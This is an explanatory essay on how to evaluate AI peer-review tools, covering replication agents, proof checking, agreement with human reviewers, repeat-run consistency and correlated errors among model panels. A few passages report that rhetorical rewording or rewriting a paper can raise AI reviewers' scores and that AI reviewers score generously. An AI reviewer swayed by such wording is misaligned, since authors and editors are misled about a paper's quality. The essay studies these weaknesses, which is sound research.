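An agent could go further and test the claim on new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 39 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tried to replicate, succeeding with 20 and failing with 19. Each agent had to extract the details of the original study, search the web for new data, plan and run an analysis, and decide whether the claim held up.

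The models did worst at finding the data. Where the human teams had used data from the web, the best model found at least one of their sources for 63% of the claims and all of their sources for only 16%. The researchers supplied the right data for the later stages. Given the data and code, GPT-5 agreed with the human team's verdict on 77% of the claims, and the other three models agreed on between 49% and 67%. Guessing would get about half.

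GPT-5 scored 95 out of 100 on running the analysis, so that stage was not its main obstacle. Some wrong verdicts came from misreading the output or departing from the plan. Others came from errors in translating the code into another programming language, which made it run more reliably but sometimes changed the numbers. All four models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. But about half of the original studies were experiments, and an agent working from a PDF can't recruit the new participants needed to replicate them.

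### Machine-checked proof

Tools can directly check more in mathematics than in any other field. In a proof language such as Lean, an author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a form that a small program can check against fixed rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

Referees can spend months looking for a gap in a long proof. If the proof is also written in Lean, they can confirm that it is correct by running the checker.

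Someone still has to read the theorem's statement. Lean verifies the theorem as written, which may not be the one mathematicians wanted. In Lean, for instance, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the author has declared both to be natural numbers, which cannot be negative. An author who overlooks this can state the wrong theorem, and Lean could accept a valid proof of it. Checking a page of definitions is far less work than checking the whole proof, but it takes someone who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean.

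Few claims outside mathematics and theoretical computer science are formal enough for a tool to check directly. A machine-learning paper may prove that a training method converges under certain conditions and then claim that it works well on real problems. The proof assistant Lean could check the first claim if someone formalised it, but the second depends on experiments.

### What no check of the paper can reach

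Most empirical claims depend on how the researchers gathered their data, and the files rarely show how. Kubota and colleagues observe that "even flawless code cannot rescue invalid data". The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel fabricated data for 55 of his publications. Crone and Green recount that three young researchers became suspicious partly because his datasets contained many duplicated rows. A program could have found these duplicates, but a more careful forger would not leave any. Other forensic checks test for patterns that are improbable in genuine data, such as too few numbers beginning with 1. That test needs at least 250 observations spread over a very wide range, which psychologists seldom have.

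Genuine data can also mislead. If the teacher who marked the tests in the walking study knew which pupils had walked and gave them the benefit of the doubt, the forty marks would look ordinary. Every rerun of the analysis would give a difference of 6 marks, and another method would probably give a similar result.

Nor can the forty marks show whether the effect would reappear with other pupils or at another school. Only a replication can test that.

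## Is agreement with human reviewers a good measure?

Researchers often test an automated reviewer by comparing its judgments with those of human reviewers. Conferences such as ICLR publish their reviews, scores and decisions, so researchers can easily collect thousands of human judgments and count how often the tool agrees with them.

The main problem with measuring agreement is that human reviewers can miss most of a paper's weaknesses. In the 1998 experiment, journal reviewers found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses. A tool that imitated them perfectly would also miss six on average, while a tool that found all eight would agree with them less and so may score worse. Agreement can show that a tool is approaching human reviewers' performance, but not that it has surpassed it.

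### How often human reviewers agree with each other

Human reviewers also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any tool can match them. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large machine learning conference, has measured this disagreement twice. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review 170 of the 1,678 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) explains that the chairs divided the reviewers at random and that authors had to reply to each committee separately. The second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the first accepted.

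The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received more than 9,000 submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. The reviewers of these papers did not know that a second committee existed. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. The table leaves out 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews.

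| | Committee B accepted | Committee B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepted | 99 | 107 |
| Committee A rejected | 96 | 462 |

The committees agreed on 561 of these 764 papers, or 73%. A tool that rejected every paper without reading it would have agreed with Committee A on 558, also 73%. The raw share of matching decisions is therefore almost useless as a test when most papers are rejected.

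The decisions were still far from random. Two committees choosing at random, with the same acceptance rate, would have disagreed on 35% of the 882 papers. The real committees disagreed on 23%, or 16% if near misses count as agreement. They agreed least about the best papers. One committee picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Carelessness can't explain all of the disagreement, because even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

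The committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Suppose each average reflects the same underlying opinion of the paper plus independent noise of the same size. A tool whose scores matched the underlying opinion perfectly would then correlate with either committee at the square root of 0.59, about 0.77. A tool can therefore match a committee better than another committee does simply because its scores contain less noise, but the underlying opinion is still only what reviewers would think on average.

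### Predicting acceptance

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated reviewer in the AI Scientist research pipeline. A model writes five reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines and then combines them into a decision, as an area chair (a senior committee member) would. The developers tested this reviewer against real conference decisions.

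Yamada and colleagues measured the *balanced accuracy* of the AI Scientist's reviewer, which is the average of the share of accepted papers it accepts and the share of rejected papers it rejects. A tool that rejects everything gets 0% on the first share and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss. The AI Scientist's reviewer reached 69% on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024. Some of those decisions may have been in the model's training data, so Yamada and colleagues also tested it on papers from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff, and it reached 66%. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, using one committee's decisions to predict the other's also gave 66%.

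The two make opposite kinds of mistake.

| | NeurIPS committee, 2021 | Automated reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers that it rejected | 52% | 17% |
| Rejected papers that it accepted | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

The conference accepted about 44% of the papers in the 2025 sample. At these rates, the tool would accept about 66%. A conference that relied on it would need a programme about 50% longer and would accept more than half of the papers its own reviewers rejected.

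Part of the difference comes from how strict each side was. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its submissions, while the tool had no quota to meet. AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem because it depends only on how a tool ranks papers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a tool gives three accepted papers 8, 6 and 5, and two rejected papers 6 and 3. Of the six possible pairs, the accepted paper scores higher in four, ties in one and scores lower in one, so the AUC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Adding two points to every score would not change the AUC, which is useful because AI reviewers tend to score generously. When Baumann and colleagues ran AI reviewers on 60 ICLR papers, the average scores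 were 7.3 with a GPT model and 6.1 with Claude, against 4.3 from human reviewers.

Baumann and colleagues also measured how well review scores predicted acceptance for 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 that had at least one human and one AI review. Average human scores had an AUC of 0.822, and average AI scores had an AUC of 0.710.

The gap of 0.11 may reflect better human judgement, but it could also have other causes. The area chairs had read the human scores before they made the decisions. If they had simply accepted the papers with the highest human averages, the human AUC would have been 1, even if the reviewers had chosen their scores at random. The chairs had the AI scores too, since the AI reviews were ones that reviewers had submitted as their own and that Pangram's detector classed as fully AI-written. A chair who suspected that a review was AI-written may have given it less weight.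 The papers also had about four reviews each, probably most of them human, and an average of three scores is steadier than a single score. A fairer test would use scores that nobody on the committee saw.

Even a fair test of agreement with human reviewers would apply only to the kind of paper tested. Yamada and colleagues found that their automated reviewer matched human decisions about as well as a second committee did. They then used it to score papers written by the AI Scientist, and reported that newer models wrote better ones. Agreement on papers by people doesn't establish that the scores mean the same thing for papers by machines, whose fluent, well-organised writing may hide unusual faults.

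### Matching scores and comments

Other tests compare the tool's score directly with the human one. *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be a poor measure of review quality. On 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, scores from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, differed from the human ones by 1.03 points on average, compared with 1.14 for the much stronger GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-5.2's reviews covered 42% of the weaknesses listed by the human reviewer they matched best, while Qwen3-8B's covered 25%.

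The small model could do well because human scores bunch together. About 70% of the scores in the test were a 5 or a 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. A tool that gave every paper a 6 would have been only about 0.97 points from the average human reviewer, closer than either model. Li and colleagues had also removed papers on which the reviewers differed widely, which makes reviewers seem to agree more than they do.

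Comparing the reviewers' comments uses more of the review. In an early test, Liang, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of GPT-4's points that a human reviewer had also raised. It was 31% for papers from the Nature journals and 39% for ICLR papers. The overlap between two human reviewers was 29% for the Nature journals and 35% for ICLR. By this measure, GPT-4 was as close to a human reviewer as another human was, though few people would now choose it to check a paper.

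A measure of agreement with human reviewers counts a criticism as a failure if no human made it, even if it is right. In the test by Li and colleagues, only 19% of the weaknesses that GPT-5.2 listed matched anything a human reviewer had written. The other 81% may include misreadings, trivial complaints and real faults that every human overlooked. If three referees of the walking study object to the self-chosen groups but none checks the subtraction, a tool that reports both problems would get credit for only one. Experts have to assess the unmatched criticisms one by one to find out which are right.

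### Asking readers which review is better

A tester can avoid matching by asking people to rate the reviews. In a survey at AAAI-26, authors and committee members gave 5,834 responses, each judging a human or an AI review on a scale from −2 to 2. Biswas and colleagues found that the AI reviews were rated better on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and improving the paper's presentation (0.54). They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

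The respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and they chose whether to answer. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and they may be less generous when rating a harsh human review of their own paper. Biswas and colleagues report that the gaps were larger among authors than among committee members, so the mix of respondents could affect the overall figures.

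Committee members were more divided when asked what the AI reviews added. About 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

King and Worthington set out to compare AI with human reviewers at their best. They used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on manuscripts before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the feedback as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper twice, once with only the experts' instructions and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search.

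In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, compared the human and AI reviews of each paper overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if the model preferred it both times. In the version with web search, the AI review won all 132 pairs that had a consistent winner.

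Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing that AI had written one review in each pair, and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 57 of 1,039 assessed claims (5.5%) in the AI reviews written without web search contradicted the manuscript, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) in the human reviews.

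These are strong results, and they came from a recent model and an unusually good set of human reviews. But the editors had not read the manuscripts, and GPT-5.5 made its overall comparison from the reviews alone. Without the manuscript, a judge can tell whether an objection is specific and plausible, but usually not whether it is correct. When the researchers later gave GPT-5.5 the manuscripts, it still rated the AI review higher in at least 132 of 134 pairs. This partly answers the criticism, although GPT-5.5 may miss some of the same problems as Claude. The check on claims is the best evidence about correctness, but it covers only statements that the manuscript can contradict, and an objection can be bad advice even if it describes the paper accurately.

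Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also objects that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that a language model had drawn up the areas for comparison, and that the editors may not have known the papers' subjects. Erz finds a win rate near 100% suspicious in itself. A rate that high shows that the judge was consistent, but a judge who always preferred the more thorough-looking review would be just as consistent.

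The study also tested only part of a reviewer's job. rapidPeer tells its reviewers to be comprehensive and not to dwell on whether a paper suits a particular journal. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, therefore treats the results as evidence about helping authors, not about helping editors decide what to publish. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or what would happen if journals switched to AI reviewing.

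Two comparisons from 2026 that Dolan mentions were less one-sided. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 manuscripts. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI-written reviews of 40 manuscripts above human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were AI-written. The choice of model, prompt or criteria could explain the difference.

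### When the judge is a model

A model can rate thousands of reviews cheaply, but its ratings can depend on how a review is worded. *Judging a Review by its Cover* tested this with 674 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS and 4,044 rewrites in which language models changed the wording but kept the judgements. Human annotators checked 50 pairs, and in 94% of their answers they said both versions would give an author equivalent feedback. A sound measure of content should therefore give both versions about the same score.

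Of the 29 measures, 23 gave the rewrites significantly different scores, and only seven met the researchers' standard for stability. Most of the unstable measures scored the rewrites higher, with one overall score rising by 5.6 points out of 100. But scores fell on the measures from ScholarPeer, which compare a review with a human one, including a drop of 1.2 points out of 10 for analytical depth. Model judges therefore don't always favour polish, so a tester can't correct for the effect of rewording by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The stable measures mostly assessed concrete things, such as the number of specific suggestions, while measures of broad qualities like fairness and comprehensiveness were unstable.

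Wording probably explains little of the large gap between AI and human reviews in the Harvard result. King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage, and also when the comparison covered only reviews of similar length. The judges in *Judging a Review by its Cover* were also smaller models than GPT-5.5. But wording could explain much of the difference between two tools whose scores are a few points apart out of 100.

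One response is to stop asking the model for an overall opinion. *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) uses a model only to pick out and classify parts of a review, then calculates the scores by formula. The formula for depth of analysis, for instance, combines the share of statements that give evidence with how specific that evidence is. In the paper's tests, no system matched human reviewers on every dimension. A tool called Reviewer2 caught 59% of the critical flaws on the benchmark's list, compared with 34% for the human reviewers, but it scored 0.38 for depth, compared with their 0.49. The list contains only flaws that a human or AI reviewer had raised and a model had accepted as valid.

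### Comparing reviews when none of them is correct

Most matching tests treat the human review as the right answer. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called GEM that doesn't. It estimates how much a tool's review reveals about what another reviewer wrote, even if that reviewer was mediocre.

The calculation uses the fact that a language model can assign a probability to any piece of text. If *x* is the tool's review and *y* is the other reviewer's, the score is

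log *P*(*y* | *x*) − log *P*(*y*)

The first term uses the probability of *y* after the model has read *x*, and the second uses the probability of *y* on its own. Suppose another referee of the walking study wrote that the pupils had chosen their own groups. The model might give that sentence a probability of 1 in 800 on its own, and 1 in 50 after reading a tool's review that makes the same objection in different words. The sentence is now 16 times as likely, a gain of 4 bits using base-2 logarithms. A review that only praises the writing would leave the probability near 1 in 800 and score close to zero. The average over many papers estimates the *mutual information* between the two reviewers, which is how much one's reviews help to predict the other's.

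Two reviews can also share information for trivial reasons, such as a similar style or the paper's topic. Xu and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite and summarise both reviews before scoring them. A variant, GEM-S, also gives the model the paper's abstract in both terms of the score, so a tool can't raise its score by repeating what the abstract reveals.

In tests, GEM and GEM-S correlated with human ratings of review quality about as well as a GPT-4o judge did. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review significantly raised the GPT-4o judge's scores but not the GEM or GEM-S scores. Under certain assumptions, a tool whose reviews are a noisier version of another's provably won't score meaningfully higher on the GEM measures. This result doesn't rank two tools that notice different things, as tools usually do in practice.

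One assumption is that the two reviewers have nothing in common except the paper. That was reasonable for the ICLR 2023 reviews that Xu and colleagues used, but many ICLR 2026 reviews are partly or wholly AI-written. A tool could now score well because it and the reviewers share a language model's habits. Xu and colleagues recommend using each year's new reviews so that a tool can't have seen them in training, but newer reviews are likely to contain more AI text.

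GEM still measures agreement. Repeating a common misreading raises a tool's score, but catching the wrong subtraction does not if no other review mentions it.

### Where human opinion is the right standard

Agreement with human reviewers is most useful for testing how well a tool judges importance. Whether a result interests a research community depends partly on that community, so a tool that predicts its members' average opinion is measuring something close to the right thing. Agreement is less useful for checking the subtraction in the walking study, because one reader who redoes it is better evidence than any number who did not. It also adds little evidence about whether walks really raise marks, since the referees have read the same PDF as the tool.

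An acceptance decision mixes all of these judgements. A tool might reach the same 66% balanced accuracy by spotting flawed methods or by recognising fashionable topics and neat figures. Agreement is even weaker evidence if developers trained the tool on past reviews, because the tool may have learned the reviewers' prejudices along with their skills.

A very low agreement score is a good reason to investigate a tool, since most human reviewers are right about some things. Testers could start with the papers on which the tool and the committee differ most and ask an independent expert to settle each dispute. The low score is deserved if the expert finds that the tool misread the papers, but not if the tool caught real errors that the committee overlooked.

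## What does a reviewer's consistency show?

Consistency is the easiest proxy measure to collect, because a tester can rerun the tool without experts, planted errors or replications. The tester can give a tool the same paper twice, or reword the paper without changing the research, and check whether the verdict stays the same. The tester can also give the same paper to several tools and compare their verdicts.

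A single tool should reach the same verdict on the same research, however often it runs and however the paper is worded. Agreement between different tools is harder to interpret, because they may all have detected a real fault or may all share the same error.

### How to measure it

The simplest statistic for repeat runs is the share of papers that get the same score both times. Two hypothetical tools, each scoring five papers twice on a scale from 1 to 10, illustrate its weakness.

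| | First run | Second run | Identical scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool C | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Tool D | 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 | 6, 6, 6, 5, 6 | 60% | −0.25 |

Tool C scores every paper one point higher on its second run, so no score repeats, but the order of the papers and the gaps between them stay the same. A conference that took the top two would choose the same papers after either run. Tool D repeats three of its five scores only because it gives nearly every paper a 6, and it ranks a different paper last in each run.

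Correlation captures this difference and suits a rewording test, which compares scores on original and reworded papers. The tester should also report the average change, since a uniform rise like Tool C's doesn't affect correlation. Real ratings show both patterns. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a model rated messages from group discussions in three runs. Total scores from different runs correlated at 0.88 but matched exactly only 56% of the time. On some narrower ratings, two models usually gave the same score, yet the reliability coefficients were low because most messages got the same rating.

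*Cohen's kappa* suits accept-or-reject verdicts from two different tools, because it takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two tools each accept 90 of 100 papers. They both accept 82 and both reject 2, so they agree on 84%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 81% of the papers (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

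A similar raw figure can mean much more when verdicts are less lopsided. For a single paper, one of the researchers behind Skepthical checked the decisions a panel of language models had made about which reviews caught which planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues report that the researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions, or 96%. Each credited a catch about a third of the time, so they would have agreed about 56% of the time by chance, and kappa was 0.91.

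### The same paper twice

In *56.5% Score Drift*, Voss (2026) describes the largest test of repeat runs, in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026. Each model reviewed each paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers, while two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did so for a percentage in the low thirties. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for between 91.5% and 100% of papers.

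The 56.5%, which the article's headline calls "drift", is the share of papers whose score did not change. Requiring the same score in all ten runs is a strict standard, since a single different score counts as a failure. Suppose that each of GPT-6 Sol's remaining papers moved only between two neighbouring scores. If nine runs gave one score and one run gave the other, two runs picked at random would differ 20% of the time. If the runs split five and five, they would differ 56% of the time. Two random runs would then match on between 76% and 91% of all 200 papers.

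Voss treats even a one-point change, such as from 6 to 7, as a basic failure in a reviewer. That seems too harsh for a tool that only advises authors, who can ignore the score, but it is fair if a conference accepts every paper scoring above 6.5.

Other recent tests give similar figures. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, had six AI reviewers rate 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, reviewing each version of a paper twice independently. The two ratings differed in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it wrote a review before rating the paper. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked models to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions and found correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version of Claude Opus.

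An automated reviewer can mark individual items consistently and still vary in its overall verdict. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, compared two models as judges of the agents' work. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on the individual items of the marking scheme, at 95% against 90% on one set of items. But it gave a submission the same overall grade in all four runs only 58% of the time, against 87% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude's inconsistent marks seem to have fallen more often on the items that decided whether a submission passed.

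Some researchers see consistency as the main thing AI can contribute. Turner (2026), in *Structured AI Integration as Quality Control for Peer Review*, proposes that AI apply explicit marking criteria to reduce the variation caused by reviewers' fatigue, mood and the order in which they read papers. Agreement among human reviewers is low. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found that one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two.

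That 0.20 isn't comparable with the 0.87 and 0.94 for Claude Opus, because the human figure compares different people and the Claude figures compare one tool with itself. A matching human test would ask the same person to review a paper again after forgetting it, which is hard to arrange. A matching AI test would compare different tools. In the study by Leysen and colleagues, the rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, so the results of a conference that chose its tool at random would also depend partly on chance.

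### When the provider replaces the model

An automated reviewer can keep its name while the model behind it changes. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. Guo tested whether verdicts stayed the same after such changes, using ICLR 2027 submissions that were still under review and the conference's scale from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Opus 4.6 gave a 3 or 4 to 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers, and Opus 5.5 to only 10%. Ninety-five papers moved from an accepting score to a rejecting one, and none moved the other way. Between two Gemini models, the share of accepting scores fell from 68% to 15% on 60 papers. When Guo reran each of the four models on a sample of about two dozen papers, at most five switched between accepting and rejecting scores.

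Telling both Opus versions that about 30% of submissions get accepted did not help. On the smaller sample, Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

The papers' ranking changed much less than their scores. On 57 papers, the two versions' percentile estimates correlated at 0.73. When each version accepted its own top 30%, their decisions matched on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 expected by chance (a kappa of about 0.6). A conference that uses rankings could therefore change models with less disruption than one that uses a fixed cut-off, because the cut-off would have to be checked again for every version.

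The newer version may have been stricter for a good reason. With evaluative wording removed, its critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version. Another model judged that the papers' text supported 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older one's. So the newer version may be finding more real faults, or giving too much weight to small ones. A tester can use a measure of consistency to detect the change, but not to decide which version to trust.

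### The same research in different words

Leysen and colleagues ran their repeat reviews as a baseline for testing how disclosed AI use affects ratings. ICLR requires authors to state how they used AI, and the researchers replaced only that statement in each paper. Statements that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research did not significantly change any tool's ratings. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step, significantly lowered the ratings of three of the six tools. A statement that AI had done everything lowered the ratings of all six.

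Such experiments may deserve less trust, but Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead to closer scrutiny, and that the tools lowered their ratings without checking the code, the data or anything else. However, the researchers used only one wording for each level of AI use, so they can't tell which part of a statement caused the drop.

Small average changes in ratings can alter many decisions. The researchers simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers that one tool rates highest, then switched one accepted paper at a time to the statement about an AI agent. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a rating without a written review, it lowered its ratings by an average of 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, but the share of its accepted papers that it rejected was 18 percentage points higher than in a repeat review. Gemini 4 Argon lowered its ratings by 0.48 points, and its share was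 16 percentage points higher. The effect on decisions depends on how many papers are rated just above the cut-off, so a tester can't work it out from the average change alone.

That simulation needs the repeat review because, without it, a tester would attribute every change to the new statement, including changes that would have happened anyway. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which rewords 504 papers from ICLR 2026, similarly has each model review ten papers ten times to measure how much its reviews ordinarily vary.

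Random variation matters less for averages over many papers. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) estimated the effects of different rhetorical styles using one review of each version, then using the mean of three. The two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.995. An author with only one paper doesn't benefit from averaging over many papers, and averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every run in the same direction.

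An automated reviewer can pass one rewording test and fail another, so testers should say which edits they tried. Guo deleted statements of limitations and negative results from 21 papers and compared the effect with that of deleting background text of the same length. The average percentile changed by little more than one point. Baumann and colleagues, however, could raise AI scores just by having a model rewrite the paper.

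### Why a consistent reviewer can still be wrong

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a tool's scores that persists from run to run, and the correlation between two runs estimates it. It limits how accurate a score can be. Let *X* be the score from one run, *T* the average score the tool would give the same paper over many runs, and *Q* the paper's true quality. *X* is *T* plus random noise, which is unrelated to *Q*. The noise therefore adds nothing to the link between the score and the truth, but it does spread the scores out. The standard deviation of *T* is √reliability times that of *X*, which gives

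correlation(*X*, *Q*) = correlation(*T*, *Q*) × √reliability

The correlation between *T* and *Q* can't be more than 1, so a score's correlation with the truth can't exceed the square root of its reliability. For a tool with a reliability of 0.5, that correlation can be at most 0.71. For Claude Opus, with reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.94, the limits are about 0.93 and 0.97, so random variation no longer limits these models much.

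A user can also raise the ceiling by averaging several runs. The average of *k* runs has a reliability of *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of one run. If one run has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four runs has a reliability of 0.8 and a ceiling of 0.89. But averaging does not change the other term in the equation. If a tool's scores actually follow the length of the reference list, averaging more runs only measures that length more precisely.

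When a reviewer gives accept-or-reject verdicts, a tester can calculate a minimum error rate without any ground truth. If two runs disagree on 20% of papers, one of the two verdicts on each of those papers is wrong, so at least 10% of all the verdicts are wrong. But high agreement doesn't guarantee a low error rate, since every verdict on which the runs agree could also be wrong.

A tool that accepts every paper is perfectly consistent, and so is one that saves its first report on each paper and reprints it. If consistency is measured as the share of identical scores, the tool that accepts every paper gets 100%. Correlation and kappa give some protection against that tool, because their formulas divide zero by zero and produce no result.

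Real tools come close to this. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of the 24 papers in Guo's main sample a score of 2. On 40 papers from ICLR 2026 whose outcomes were known, their ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51. Their percentile estimates did better, at 0.66 and 0.72, so much of the problem lay in the rating scale and how the models used it. Part of GPT-6 Astra's consistency in *Into the Unknown* has a similar explanation. Its runs agreed perfectly on whether submissions met both of the benchmark's first two criteria, because it never judged that a submission did.

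The two most consistent reviewers in the study by Leysen and colleagues disagreed on most papers. One was Jev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, and the other was Claude Sonnet 5.5 when asked only for a rating. Each changed its rating on only 5% or 6% of papers. Jev rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while Sonnet rated 17% that highly. Their verdicts must therefore conflict on at least 82% of the papers, and in each of those cases one of the two is wrong despite its consistency.

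### When agreement between tools is a fault

Automated reviewers often disagree with one another. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) describes a test of four models on 200 articles already published in leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another for all 200, so these two disagreed on 165. Publication doesn't show that the lenient model was right, since a published article may still need work, but a journal's choice of model would largely determine what happened to the papers submitted to it.

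Averaging the scores of several tools works well if their errors are independent, but badly if they make the same errors. When errors are independent, one tool's overly high score tends to offset another's overly low score.

A short calculation gives the size of the loss. Suppose *n* reviewers each give a paper its true score plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation *r*. The variance of their average score is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

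[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *m* reviewers with independent errors has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective size:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Eight reviewers with an error correlation, *r*, of 0.3 have an effective size of 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6. Adding more reviewers soon stops helping, because the effective size can never exceed 1/*r*.

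| Error correlation | Effective size of eight reviewers | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | none |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) tests such panels on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did. Eight models from different families together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated with one another as those of humans.

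If each model were as accurate as one human and human errors were independent, the formula would give a correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 between the models' errors. Human errors are correlated too, so the correlation between the models' errors is probably somewhat higher.

The eight models' combined reviews also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Some of those objections may have been wrong, so these figures don't show how often the models missed known errors. The measure also doesn't count problems that only the models raised, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) points out.

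Newsroom America reports that when the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. A tester who measured only agreement among the models would have recorded an improvement. The researchers tried six remedies, including more varied models, instructions not to conform and pointing out missed weaknesses. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

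The study also had nine AI systems decide whether to accept each paper. When they worked from AI reviews, all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions. If each had contradicted it on 30% of papers independently of the others, all nine would have done so on about one paper in 50,000. The conference may have been wrong in some of these cases, since two NeurIPS committees often disagree about the same paper. When the systems worked from the original human reviews, the figure fell to 5.8%, but the comparison favours those reviews because the conferences had used them to make the decisions.

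Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern at ICLR 2026. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. If two AI reviewers' scores were related only through their link to human scores, they would correlate at about 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.02. Noise in the human scores makes that estimate too low, but probably not by enough to explain 0.49. The models probably share something else, which could be an ability to detect faults that people overlook or a common bias.

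The wording of the reviews suggests that at least some of reviewers' consistency is habit. Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 60 papers. They used software that turns each review into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar content and phrasing. They then measured how close the lists were, with a value of 1 meaning that two lists point in exactly the same direction.

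| Reviews compared | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Of the same paper | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Of different papers | 0.47 | 0.65 (GPT-5.1), 0.55 (Claude) |

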